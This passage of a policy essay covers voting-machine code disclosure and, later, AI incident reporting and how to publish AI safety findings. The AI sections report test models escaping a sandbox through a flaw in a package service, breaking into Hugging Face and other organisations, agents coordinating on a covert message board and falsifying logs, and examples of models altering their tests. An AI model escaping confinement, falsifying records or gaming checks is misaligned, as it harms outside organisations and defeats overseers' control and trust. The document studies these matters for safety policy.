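Someone has to be responsible for publishing warnings, because members who already have them gain little from releasing them. NASA's staff have this duty, but an ISAC works for the companies that pay for it. The 2022 reporting law also requires CISA to publish anonymised findings from the compulsory reports every quarter. If those findings are mainly totals for each type of attack, they will help officials follow trends but give a plant engineer little to act on.

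## Voting machine source code, secret or open to inspection

Keeping vote-counting software secret can damage trust in an election result even when there is nothing to hide. A telephone company can run a good network while keeping its outage reports confidential, but an election office also needs the loser's supporters to accept the result. Suppose a machine with flawless software reports 52,000 votes for Alvarez and 48,000 for Brandt. If officials won't let anyone inspect the software, Brandt's supporters can't see that it is flawless.

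The secret ballot makes a voting machine's results harder to check. A bank customer can check her balance against her receipts, but a voter can't take home proof of how she voted, because she could then sell her vote. Bishop and Wagner (2007) warn in *Risks of E-voting* that without audits, officials may be unable to rebut a suspicion of tampering.

### The leaked Diebold code

In 2003 the source code of a Diebold touchscreen voting machine appeared on the internet. Manufacturers had long said that keeping their code secret made it safer. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, examined almost 50,000 lines of the leaked code and found little to support that claim.

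The machine kept no paper record of votes. Each voter inserted a smartcard from a poll worker, but the machine did not use cryptography to check that the card was genuine, so a voter could program her own cards and vote repeatedly. The programmers had also written an encryption key into the software and left it unchanged since at least 1998. A system that followed Kerckhoffs's principle would have remained secure after the leak, because its owners could have changed the key.

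Kohno and colleagues argued that outsiders could have discovered and carried out even the most serious attacks in the paper without the source code. Reviewers hired by Maryland and Ohio supported the findings, and many of the flaws were still present in machines Maryland had recently bought. Feldman, Halderman and Felten (2006) studied a Diebold machine they had obtained from a private party and showed that someone alone with it for one minute could install software that stole votes and altered the logs to match.

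Kohno and colleagues wanted voting software to be developed in the open. They acknowledged that even if the code were published, someone would still have to confirm that the machines were running it.

### California's confidential annexes

In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, gave university researchers three manufacturers' voting equipment and source code. The researchers published reports with closed annexes, much as nuclear regulators do. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) uses numbered markers to refer to an annex that holds file names, function names and line numbers. The public could learn that Sequoia apparently used the same secret keys in every machine it sold, but not where to find them in the code.

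Bishop and Wagner, who led the review, say the teams tried to convey how serious the flaws were without giving attackers a "road map". This is difficult. They mention in their own article that one of the three manufacturers had used its name as a permanent password, which leaves an attacker only three names to try.

Bowen withdrew approval from the systems on 3 August, two weeks after the Sequoia team finished, and reapproved them under stricter conditions. The review was incomplete. The team had the code for six weeks, but the Sequoia software had more than 800,000 lines, and an engineer inspecting about 100 an hour would need 8,000 hours to read it all. Blaze and colleagues thought a sophisticated attacker could probably match or exceed their attacks without seeing the code. If so, the annexes would delay only less capable attackers.

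Publication did not make other states act. Until the end of 2019, Georgia used the same Diebold models that California had reviewed, and it did not patch the flaws. California moved faster because Bowen had commissioned the review and had the power to withdraw approval.

### Switzerland's published code

Swiss law required the source code of internet voting systems used on a large scale to be published. In 2019 the national postal service, Swiss Post, released the code of a system built by the Spanish company Scytl and invited hackers to attack a test version. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post rolls out more secure version of e-voting platform*, thousands of hackers failed to get into the electronic ballot box. However, people who read the code found serious errors.

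The first error was in the proof that nobody had changed the votes. Several servers shuffle the encrypted votes before decryption so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could replace some votes while shuffling, so each server has to prove that it output the same votes it received, without revealing their new order.

The proof uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. In simplified form, a server commits to a number m by publishing

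g^r × h^m

where g and h are public numbers and r is random. The server should be unable to change m afterwards, but this holds only if it doesn't know a number x for which h = g^x. Suppose it knows that x is 3. It can commit to m = 2 with r = 5, which gives g^11, and later claim that m was 1 and r was 8, which also gives g^11.

Outsiders could not check how Swiss Post's system generated the public numbers used in its proofs, so a server might know x, the secret value relating them. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that such a server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification. Attacking the test servers would probably not have revealed this flaw, because the software was running as written.

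In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues describe further flaws. One was also in an older version that several cantons had used in binding votes, and another was in a system used for a state election in Australia. Swiss Post's terms of access banned researchers from publishing a flaw until 45 days after the last message about it, so each new message could restart the 45-day wait. The researchers avoided these terms by using copies circulating online, then agreed on a publication schedule with Swiss Post and the government.

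Swiss Post abandoned the system that July. It published the code of a replacement in 2021 and set up a permanent reward programme for finding flaws. The law now requires ongoing public scrutiny. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems* lists three duties: publication of the code, a permanent reward programme and independent examinations commissioned by the government.

Most of the reports Swiss Post receives are not useful. In three months it received 103, rejected 84 and accepted five, according to its *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025). In a public attack test in July 2026, it confirmed six of 85 reports. The most serious could have made the voting server unavailable but could not have affected votes already cast, according to Dauner's *Hacker test passed* (2026).

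Public code does not prevent every failure. On 8 March 2026, Basel could not count 2,048 electronic votes because all the keys to the electronic ballot box had failed, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). Officials could have forced open a box of paper ballots. Prosecutors opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud, and the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year.

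### Georgia's sealed report

Most American voters mark a paper ballot by hand. In Georgia, in-person voters choose candidates on a Dominion Voting Systems touchscreen. The machine prints a ballot with their choices in small text and in a QR code. A scanner then counts the votes from the QR code, not the text.

Voters who objected to Georgia's voting system sued, and the court let their expert, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, test a machine with his colleague Drew Springall. They found that an attacker who broke into a county's central election computer could alter the file that sets the ballot shown on each touchscreen. When workers loaded the altered file, it could install vote-changing software on every touchscreen in the county.

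AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, reported that the judge sealed the report because someone might use it to hack an election. Local officials in Coffee County had already let outsiders copy data, including Georgia's software, from the election equipment in January 2021. Skoglund (2022), another expert for the voters, traced copies to at least ten people in at least seven organisations.

| Date | Who gained access | What they could see |
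|---|---|---|
| January to June 2021 | At least ten people | Copies of the software |
| July 2021 | Lawyers for Georgia's secretary of state | Halderman's report |
| December 2021 | The court told the parties to share it with Dominion | Halderman's report |
| February 2022 | The court let Halderman share it with CISA | Halderman's report |
| June 2022 | The public | A short CISA advisory on nine flaws |
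| June 2023 | The public | Halderman's report with a few redactions |

Sealing the report still had some value, because someone with a copy of the software would have had to find the flaws, which took Halderman and Springall about 12 person-weeks. But parts of 16 other states used the same touchscreen, and their officials had only the advisory to help them judge how urgent the problem was. A version of the report for election officials, with the attack steps removed, would have been a better compromise in 2022.

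The eventual release did not lead Georgia to update its voting machines sooner. Dominion's updated software received federal certification in March 2023, but Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the state would not install it until after the 2024 presidential election.

### The case for secrecy

Opponents of publication have better arguments than the claim that closed code is safer. One is that researchers work under unrealistic conditions. Georgia's defenders said Halderman had found the flaws only because of his unusual access, and that security procedures would stop a real attack. Dominion hired the research organisation MITRE to assess the attacks, and Halderman quotes MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) as calling them "operationally infeasible". Swiss Post similarly said in 2019 that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help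 from several insiders.

The weakness in this argument is that a voting system must also guard against insiders. MITRE assumed that access to the equipment was strictly controlled, but events in Coffee County had already disproved this. The Swiss proofs were meant to protect the result even if only one of the servers was honest, so a flaw that helped a dishonest server defeated their purpose.

The time it takes to fix machines is a stronger argument for secrecy. Dominion's update spent about five months in federal testing, and Georgia then had to install it in 159 counties. If a researcher publishes an attack in October, officials can't fix the machines by November. This justifies delaying publication close to an election, but Georgia's election was still almost 17 months away when the report came out.

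Publication can also feed false claims of fraud. After the 2020 election, Donald Trump's supporters accused Dominion of switching votes, and in 2023 Fox News paid the company $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over broadcasting such claims. Halderman says he knows of no evidence that anyone has used the flaws to change votes. But he tested a machine with no data from past elections, so he could not have told from his tests whether anyone had. Officials need other evidence to answer that question, whether the code is public or secret.

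### The German court's test

About two million Germans voted on computers in the 2005 federal election. The machines, made by the Dutch company Nedap, produced no paper record for voters to check. Two voters, Ulrich Wiesner and his father Joachim, challenged their use. In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. It found that the rules allowing the machines were unconstitutional, but let the election stand because there was no evidence that the machines had miscounted.

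Published code does not meet this test, because most citizens can't read it, and a programmer who can still doesn't know whether the machines in the polling station are running it. The Swiss proofs would probably fail the test too, because checking them takes a cryptographer. The court did not rule out computers, and suggested that a machine could also record votes outside its electronic memory, for example on paper that the voter can check.

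### Software independence and audits

In 2006 the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack called a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. The 2003 Diebold machine does not meet this definition because its software keeps the only record of the votes. Hand-marked ballots counted by a scanner do meet it, as long as someone keeps the paper safe and checks it.

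A risk-limiting audit checks the paper ballots without necessarily counting all of them. Suppose a scanner has recorded how it read each of the 100,000 ballots in the race between Alvarez and Brandt. Officials choose ballots at random and compare each one with its record.

Alvarez leads by 4,000 votes. Switching one ballot from Brandt to Alvarez changes the lead by two, so if Brandt really tied or won, at least 2,000 records must be wrong. That is 2% of them. The chance that a sample of 149 ballots would miss every error is at most

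0.98^149 ≈ 4.9%

If all 149 ballots match, officials can stop. If some don't, they check more, and if doubt remains, they count every ballot by hand and use that result. The "risk limit", here 5%, is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Closer races need larger samples.

| Alvarez | Brandt | Fewest wrong records that could hide a tie or a Brandt win | Ballots to check |
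|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | 48,000 | 2,000 | About 150 |
| 50,250 | 49,750 | 250 | About 1,200 |
| 50,010 | 49,990 | 10 | About 26,000 |

Real audits use somewhat larger samples so that one innocent error doesn't force a full count. If officials can't match individual ballots to the scanner's records, a common method needs about 3,800 ballots on average for the first race.

Anyone can watch this check, and most people can follow it, although they have to take the formula for the sample size partly on trust. The check also makes it much less important whether the code is secret. Even if an attacker had the source code and Halderman's unredacted report, and reversed the outcome by altering the scanner's records, the check would still have at least a 95% chance of catching it. Brandt's supporters would not have to trust Dominion, the state or Halderman.

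The audit works only if the printed text correctly shows the voter's choices. If Georgia's touchscreens printed the wrong QR code but the right text, an audit that compared the two could catch the error, but if both showed the same wrong vote, only the voter could notice. Halderman's team ran a mock election on machines that changed one vote on every printout, and only about 6% of voters reported an error. At that rate, switching 250 votes across 50 polling places would produce about 15 complaints, and officials could not tell whether those voters were mistaken. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem.

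Audits also can't detect a breach of privacy. Halderman and his students found a separate flaw in Dominion's scanners that endangered ballot secrecy, and checking the count would not have exposed it. Outside inspection of the code is still useful for finding such flaws, and it is essential for Swiss internet voting, which has no paper ballots to audit.

### American practice in 2026

Federal guidelines adopted in 2021 require software independence in new voting systems, but states can keep using systems certified under older rules. Most manufacturers still show their code only to testing laboratories and some state reviewers. Colorado carried out the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017, and several other states have since adopted them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend that every state use these audits by 2028.

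In Georgia's 2020 presidential race, Joe Biden led by about 12,000 votes out of five million, so officials audited the result by counting every ballot by hand instead of taking a sample. The count confirmed that he had won. But for most people who voted in person, the counters were reading text printed by a touchscreen machine, so the audit could not show that the text matched what each voter had chosen.

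In 2024 Georgia's legislature banned QR codes from the official count starting on 1 July 2026, but it did not find a replacement. Thanawala and Brumback (2026), in *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, report that a week before the deadline, lawmakers postponed the change until 2028. Some voting rights groups had supported a delay because a rushed change could confuse polling stations. Less than two weeks before early voting began in October, the State Election Board's executive director asked the Trump administration to examine the machines and prohibit QR-code counting, according to Groves (2026), in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*.

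The lawsuit that produced Halderman's report ended in 2025, when the judge ruled that the voters lacked standing to sue. Her earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2023), suggested counting printed ballots without QR codes and doing more and broader audits. Halderman says the existing touchscreens can already print such ballots. Lawmakers now want a new system in time for the 2028 presidential election. They could require readable ballots and audits of every major race without first deciding whether the manufacturer must publish its code.

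## Reporting AI incidents and flaws

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. California law already required AI developers to report serious incidents to the state, but officials decided that this one did not qualify. The public found out because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and OpenAI later realised that its own models were responsible.

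### The break-ins of summer 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that stop them from attacking computers. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the test answers. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on 10 August, quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

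Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July, which led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

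The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

| What happened | When | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model entered an outside organisation's systems | April | 30 July | Anthropic |
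| OpenAI agents reportedly hijacked a German website | May | 4 September | Reuters |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |

The quickest disclosure came from a victim that had noticed the attack. The other two took at least three months.

### What the developers published

Anthropic's account contained a lot that other developers could use. CyberScoop reports that the three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and continued the attack. Mythos 5 also noted such signs, but took a system date in 2026 as proof that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an unreleased model, stopped. Another company could check its own models for the same mistakes, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from these details.

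Anthropic did not name the organisations, and reports differ on whether they had detected the intrusions. CyberScoop says two of the three had not done so before Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* says none had, and that Anthropic had not yet reached one of them when it published. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case and rerun the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation with two newer models. Anthropic found that the newer models took harmful actions much less often, though still at "concerning rates", and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That statement was true, so the result is weak evidence of what the models would do on a real network.

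On 26 August, OpenAI published a long technical report that lists its planned remedies, including tighter security for its research network, automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and a more centralised team for handling incidents. OpenAI also gave access to outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had discovered a covert message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

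Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but could not establish whether OpenAI missed a chance to stop them. The German case is another gap, since it became public only through the press, nine days after OpenAI's report.

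### Why California's law did not apply

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident", and it recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury
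- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack injured no one and seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks as one possible cause of a catastrophe, but an attack must still cause harm on that scale to qualify.

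The fourth kind is a closer fit because it does not require any harm. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED treats this as excluding OpenAI's test. The exclusion seems narrower, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The falsified logs look like deception too.

Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", more than two weeks before the investigators published their findings about the logs. He may still have been right, since someone would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the law does not explain how to judge that. But the case was less clear than it would seem from the injury and damage thresholds alone.

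State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers also narrowed SB 53 before passing it, dropping a requirement for independent audits and excluding models that require less computation to answer opponents' concerns. OpenAI, which had opposed the vetoed bill, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

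### Four sets of rules

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice adds detailed deadlines.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The four kinds of incident above | The same four | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
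| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, on the same basis | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
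| Can the public request it? | No | No | No | Generally confidential |
| Yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | None required |

All three states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says the state opened its online portal for developers on 10 November.

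New York's shorter deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's definition of an incident almost word for word. The European code, which sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, comes closer to covering the attack. But a company could still argue that the breach was not serious enough, or that the AI Act generally excludes the testing of models that are not yet on the market. Only one of OpenAI's two models was already public.

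The state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) estimated in July that only a handful of models had passed this threshold, and put the EU's threshold at a tenth of it. A developer that trains an equally capable model with less computation may not have to report incidents involving it. California encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them.

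If a developer's model breaks into an organisation's systems, none of these reporting rules requires the developer to tell that organisation. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require it in some cases. Hugging Face did not need to be told, but at least two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases did.

### What the public will learn

The reporting section of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. State officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send lawmakers a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed.

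The first of these reports could show a total of zero for a year in which models from four companies entered outsiders' systems, because none of the summer's break-ins triggered the law. The total may be higher if a developer has reported something the public has not heard about. A legislator who read only the total would be badly misled.

Anonymity will also be difficult, because few companies train such large models and readers could probably identify the company from any detailed account of an incident. Officials may respond by publishing only totals, from which other developers would learn almost nothing. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives its office more discretion, allowing the yearly report to include any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of these models.

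The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its safety framework and the law's other disclosure rules. An audit could therefore reveal a weak procedure for isolating tests before a model escapes, but only if the company had committed to a better one in its framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York first passed a similar audit requirement and then dropped it during negotiations.

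### Reporting a flaw before it causes harm

Outside researchers often find AI model flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argued that the arrangements for reporting these flaws are far less developed than those for ordinary software. The paper, whose 34 authors include specialists in AI, law and software security, made three proposals.

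The first is a standard report form. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, lists the form's main fields: the system and time, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and which policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the researcher should also say how often the bad answer appears.

The frequency matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a researcher finds a form of words that gets past a model's safety rules in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. If the developer's engineers try it 10 times, the chance that it fails every time is

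0.85^10 ≈ 20%

Without the researcher's figure, those engineers might reject a real flaw as a false alarm. It is much easier to confirm that a controller freezes whenever it receives a particular message.

The second proposal is that developers run disclosure programmes that accept reports of safety flaws as well as security bugs, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A developer's terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which researchers may need in order to test a model properly. US copyright law has no separate exemption for research into harmful AI outputs.

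The third is a coordination centre for transferable flaws, which are found in one AI model but also affect models from other developers. If a researcher reports such a flaw to only one company, that company may fix its model while the others remain exposed, and news of the fix could prompt attackers to try the same prompt on the other models. The centre would pass the report to every affected developer and to companies that build products on their models, then publish it after a delay.

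CERT/CC already does similar work for ordinary software, but an AI centre would have two extra difficulties. It could not easily work out who was affected, because many products use another company's model without saying so. It also could not get a fix to everyone, because developers cannot update copies of models that people have downloaded and run themselves. The centre would also hold a collection of unfixed flaws valuable to attackers, like the EU database that security experts worried about in 2023.

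### What exists now

Parts of the first two proposals exist. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, published standard wording that developers can use to protect good-faith AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to look for ways around their models' safeguards. However, OpenAI's 2025 programme on biological risks required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, so a researcher who found a flaw that also affected other developers' models could not simply warn those developers.

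No public centre of the kind Longpre and colleagues described seems to be operating yet. The closest thing is probably the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Like many closed groups, it has the weakness of excluding others who could contribute, in this case smaller developers and independent researchers.

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone and groups reports about the same incident. Most of the reports come from the press. The AI Vulnerability Database catalogues weaknesses in models. MITRE, a US research organisation, runs a scheme in which companies exchange anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems.

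Like NASA's reports, the AI Incident Database can show that a type of failure has happened but not how common it is. It mostly contains events that journalists noticed. Nobody outside Anthropic could have added the company's April incident before July, when Anthropic itself found it.

### The case for an independent investigator

OpenAI chose who would investigate the Hugging Face attack, which days they would study and which questions they would not examine. After an air crash, the NTSB makes those decisions, not the airline. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but does not require it to investigate what caused the incidents. The state's attorney general has opened an inquiry into the attack, but it could lead to penalties, which gives employees a reason to say as little as possible.

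Expertise is one obstacle. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, observes that AI companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. A small public agency might struggle to hire people who can read a model's logs as well as the engineers who built it. The NTSB deals with this problem by inviting the manufacturer to take part in its investigations, and METR and Redwood Research showed that outsiders can do at least some of the work.

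Investigations like the NTSB's may also be too slow for AI. The NTSB hopes to finish its report on the UPS crash 18 months after the accident, whereas OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after admitting responsibility. In 18 months, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model several times. But an investigator could issue urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB can. Some causes also outlast the model. A test environment wrongly connected to the internet is at least as dangerous with next year's model, and probably more so.

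Developers could also reasonably worry about security, because the investigator would see details of unreleased models and of the methods those models used to break into other systems. A workable answer is to apply Illinois's rules for auditors, which let a developer restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read material on its premises. A developer could use the same restrictions to obstruct an investigation, so someone else would need to settle disputes about them.

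People also disagree about who should run such a body. Congressman Ro Khanna, who opposed Wiener's first bill, wants a federal institute. That makes sense for companies whose models people use in every state, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. California is moving first. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) recommends wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are recommendations, and independent testing is a different job from investigating why something went wrong.

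### The case for near-miss reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Under the three state laws, developers have to report one only if it involves dangerous deception. The summer's events strongly support reporting more near misses. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records and halt its cybersecurity tests, and the review uncovered the three incidents. If a reporting scheme had circulated a warning after the April incident, OpenAI might have checked its own sandbox before July. But Anthropic would have had to notice the incident in April, and it did not.

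A single developer may also run too few tests to detect the problem. Willison (2026), a blogger who quotes Anthropic's figures, reports three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a smaller company that ran 10,000 similar tests would have about an 81% chance of seeing no incidents. Another company's rate could be very different, because it depends on how many of its tests can reach the internet, but a company that saw no incidents could easily conclude that its precautions were working.

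California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Officials could receive more reports than they can handle if developers had to send one whenever a model tried something forbidden during a test. Some tests ask the model to do something normally forbidden. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it did. A narrower trigger, such as a model reaching a system that nobody had authorised it to enter, would avoid most of these reports. Under that rule, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have produced three reports.

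Compulsory reporting might also discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never reads its old logs never has to report the incidents recorded in them. Aviation has partly solved this problem by rewarding pilots who report promptly. A similar rule could waive the penalty for an accidental breakout if the developer reported it within days and warned the victim. The protection would need limits, as it does for pilots, or a company could keep running careless tests and avoid penalties by reporting each breakout.

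Individual engineers could also report near misses. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both protect certain employees who raise concerns, but SB 53's protection covers violations of the law and specific, substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who left a test connected to the internet without causing harm would probably be unsure whether SB 53 protected them. A body like NASA could remove the names of the engineer and the company from the report, then advise every developer to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each test.

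Publishing each company's near-miss count could be unfair to the companies that search hardest. A developer that reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents would look worse than one that reviewed none. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports that Wiener and other politicians want the companies to agree on common safety protocols. Those protocols could require every company to search its test records in the same way and to publish how many runs it checked as well as how many incidents it found.

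## Choosing how to publish an AI safety finding

Researchers who find a flaw in an AI model often have to decide what to publish before the flaw has hurt anyone. An attacker can hardly use a model's tendency to cheat on its training tasks, but could use a way into the company's unreleased models the day it was published. A publication rule strict enough to protect the unreleased models would also keep other developers from learning about the cheating.

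### Five kinds of finding

| Finding | Invented example | What other developers learn | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour in training | A model alters the tests that check its code | What to look for in their own training | Usually little |
| Dangerous-capability result | A model helps novices with a hazardous laboratory step | Which tests to run before a release | Which model to use, and for what |
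| Transferable flaw | One form of words gets past several companies' models | That their own models need fixing | A method that works on all of them |
| Weakness in a safeguard | A filter misses a request split over several messages | A reason to test their own filters | How to get past this filter |
| Gap in model security | Too many staff accounts can copy a model's weights | Little, because the precaution is well known | Where to break in |

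As in Swire's model, it makes sense to decide whether to publish each fact separately, rather than the document as a whole. A company can publish an account of the cheating model but leave out the name of the server where it keeps its weights.

A gap in model security is the AI safety finding most like an ordinary software flaw, because the company can close it and then describe it. But if someone copies the model's weights first, closing the gap does not undo the theft. In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned security controls only in general terms, to avoid weakening them. They included fake model weights as bait for intruders. Like Swire's covered pit, the bait works only while intruders cannot tell where it is. Announcing that some files are fake does not reveal which ones, and may make a thief doubt the real ones.

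### How AI differs from the engineering precedents

A programmer can often fix a bug like the plant controller's by changing a few lines of code, then send the malformed message again to check that the controller keeps running. An AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and either may only make the bad behaviour rarer. Suppose engineers retrain a model, try an attack 300 times and never succeed. The attack could still work 1% of the time, because the chance of 300 failures at that rate is

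0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

If an attack still works 1% of the time after a fix, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A promise to publish "after the fix" is therefore vaguer for AI than for most software.

Developers have an advantage when a model runs on their own computers, because a new filter protects every user at once, much as Sprint's network block protected Jeep owners. Anthropic's 2024 plans for handling jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) included quickly retraining its filters and adjusting the model's instructions if no patch was ready.

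Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The owner of a plant with a faulty controller wants the fix, but someone misusing a downloaded model doesn't want one and can keep the old copy indefinitely. Publishing a way past that model's safeguards may still do little extra harm, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by retraining the model. It does much more harm if the same method also works on models that companies host themselves.

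A flaw can transfer from one AI model to another because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. When the CODESYS software had flaws, one supplier could write a fix for hundreds of manufacturers. No common supplier can fix a flaw that transfers between AI models, so each developer has to find its own fix.

Competitors are often best placed to act on a finding about training. An airline can learn from the UPS crash that it should inspect its engine mounts without learning how to build a better aircraft. But an explanation of why a model learned to cheat may include training methods that a rival would like to copy.

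Later models may also train on what researchers publish, a problem accident investigators don't have because engines don't learn from their reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggests that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies from its training data, so that a model would have to work them out for itself. The review ends with a "canary", a long unique string that lets developers find the document and exclude it from training, but only if they search for it.

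### Testing the analogy with computer security

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that AI developers can learn from the way security researchers came to reject secrecy as a main defence. They ask what developers should tell whom and what the drawbacks of secrecy would be, but they do not want developers to disclose every detail.

One of their recommendations is to borrow the threat model, a statement of which attacks a system should resist, under what conditions, and which attacks are out of scope. They think AI researchers have said more about what their systems guarantee than about what they don't guarantee. This part of the analogy works well. If a developer has tested a filter only in English, saying so warns a hospital in Seoul not to rely on it. The disclosure also gives attackers the idea of writing in Korean, but they could try that in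 minutes anyway.

Hall and colleagues also defend publishing attacks, arguing that someone else may find the flaw anyway and that publication pushes the designer to fix it. Both arguments are familiar from the full-disclosure debate. The first applies to AI too, but pressure on the designer is less useful when nobody knows how to make a complete fix.

Their case study of anonymised data is a better precedent for flaws like that. Companies and governments released data about people, such as Netflix viewing histories, with the names removed, and researchers showed that individuals were still identifiable. Nobody could take back the released data, and no method of anonymising it proved perfect, but organisations now seem less willing to publish such datasets. Similarly, proof that people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model will not repair existing copies, but it can inform the decision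 whether to release the next model.

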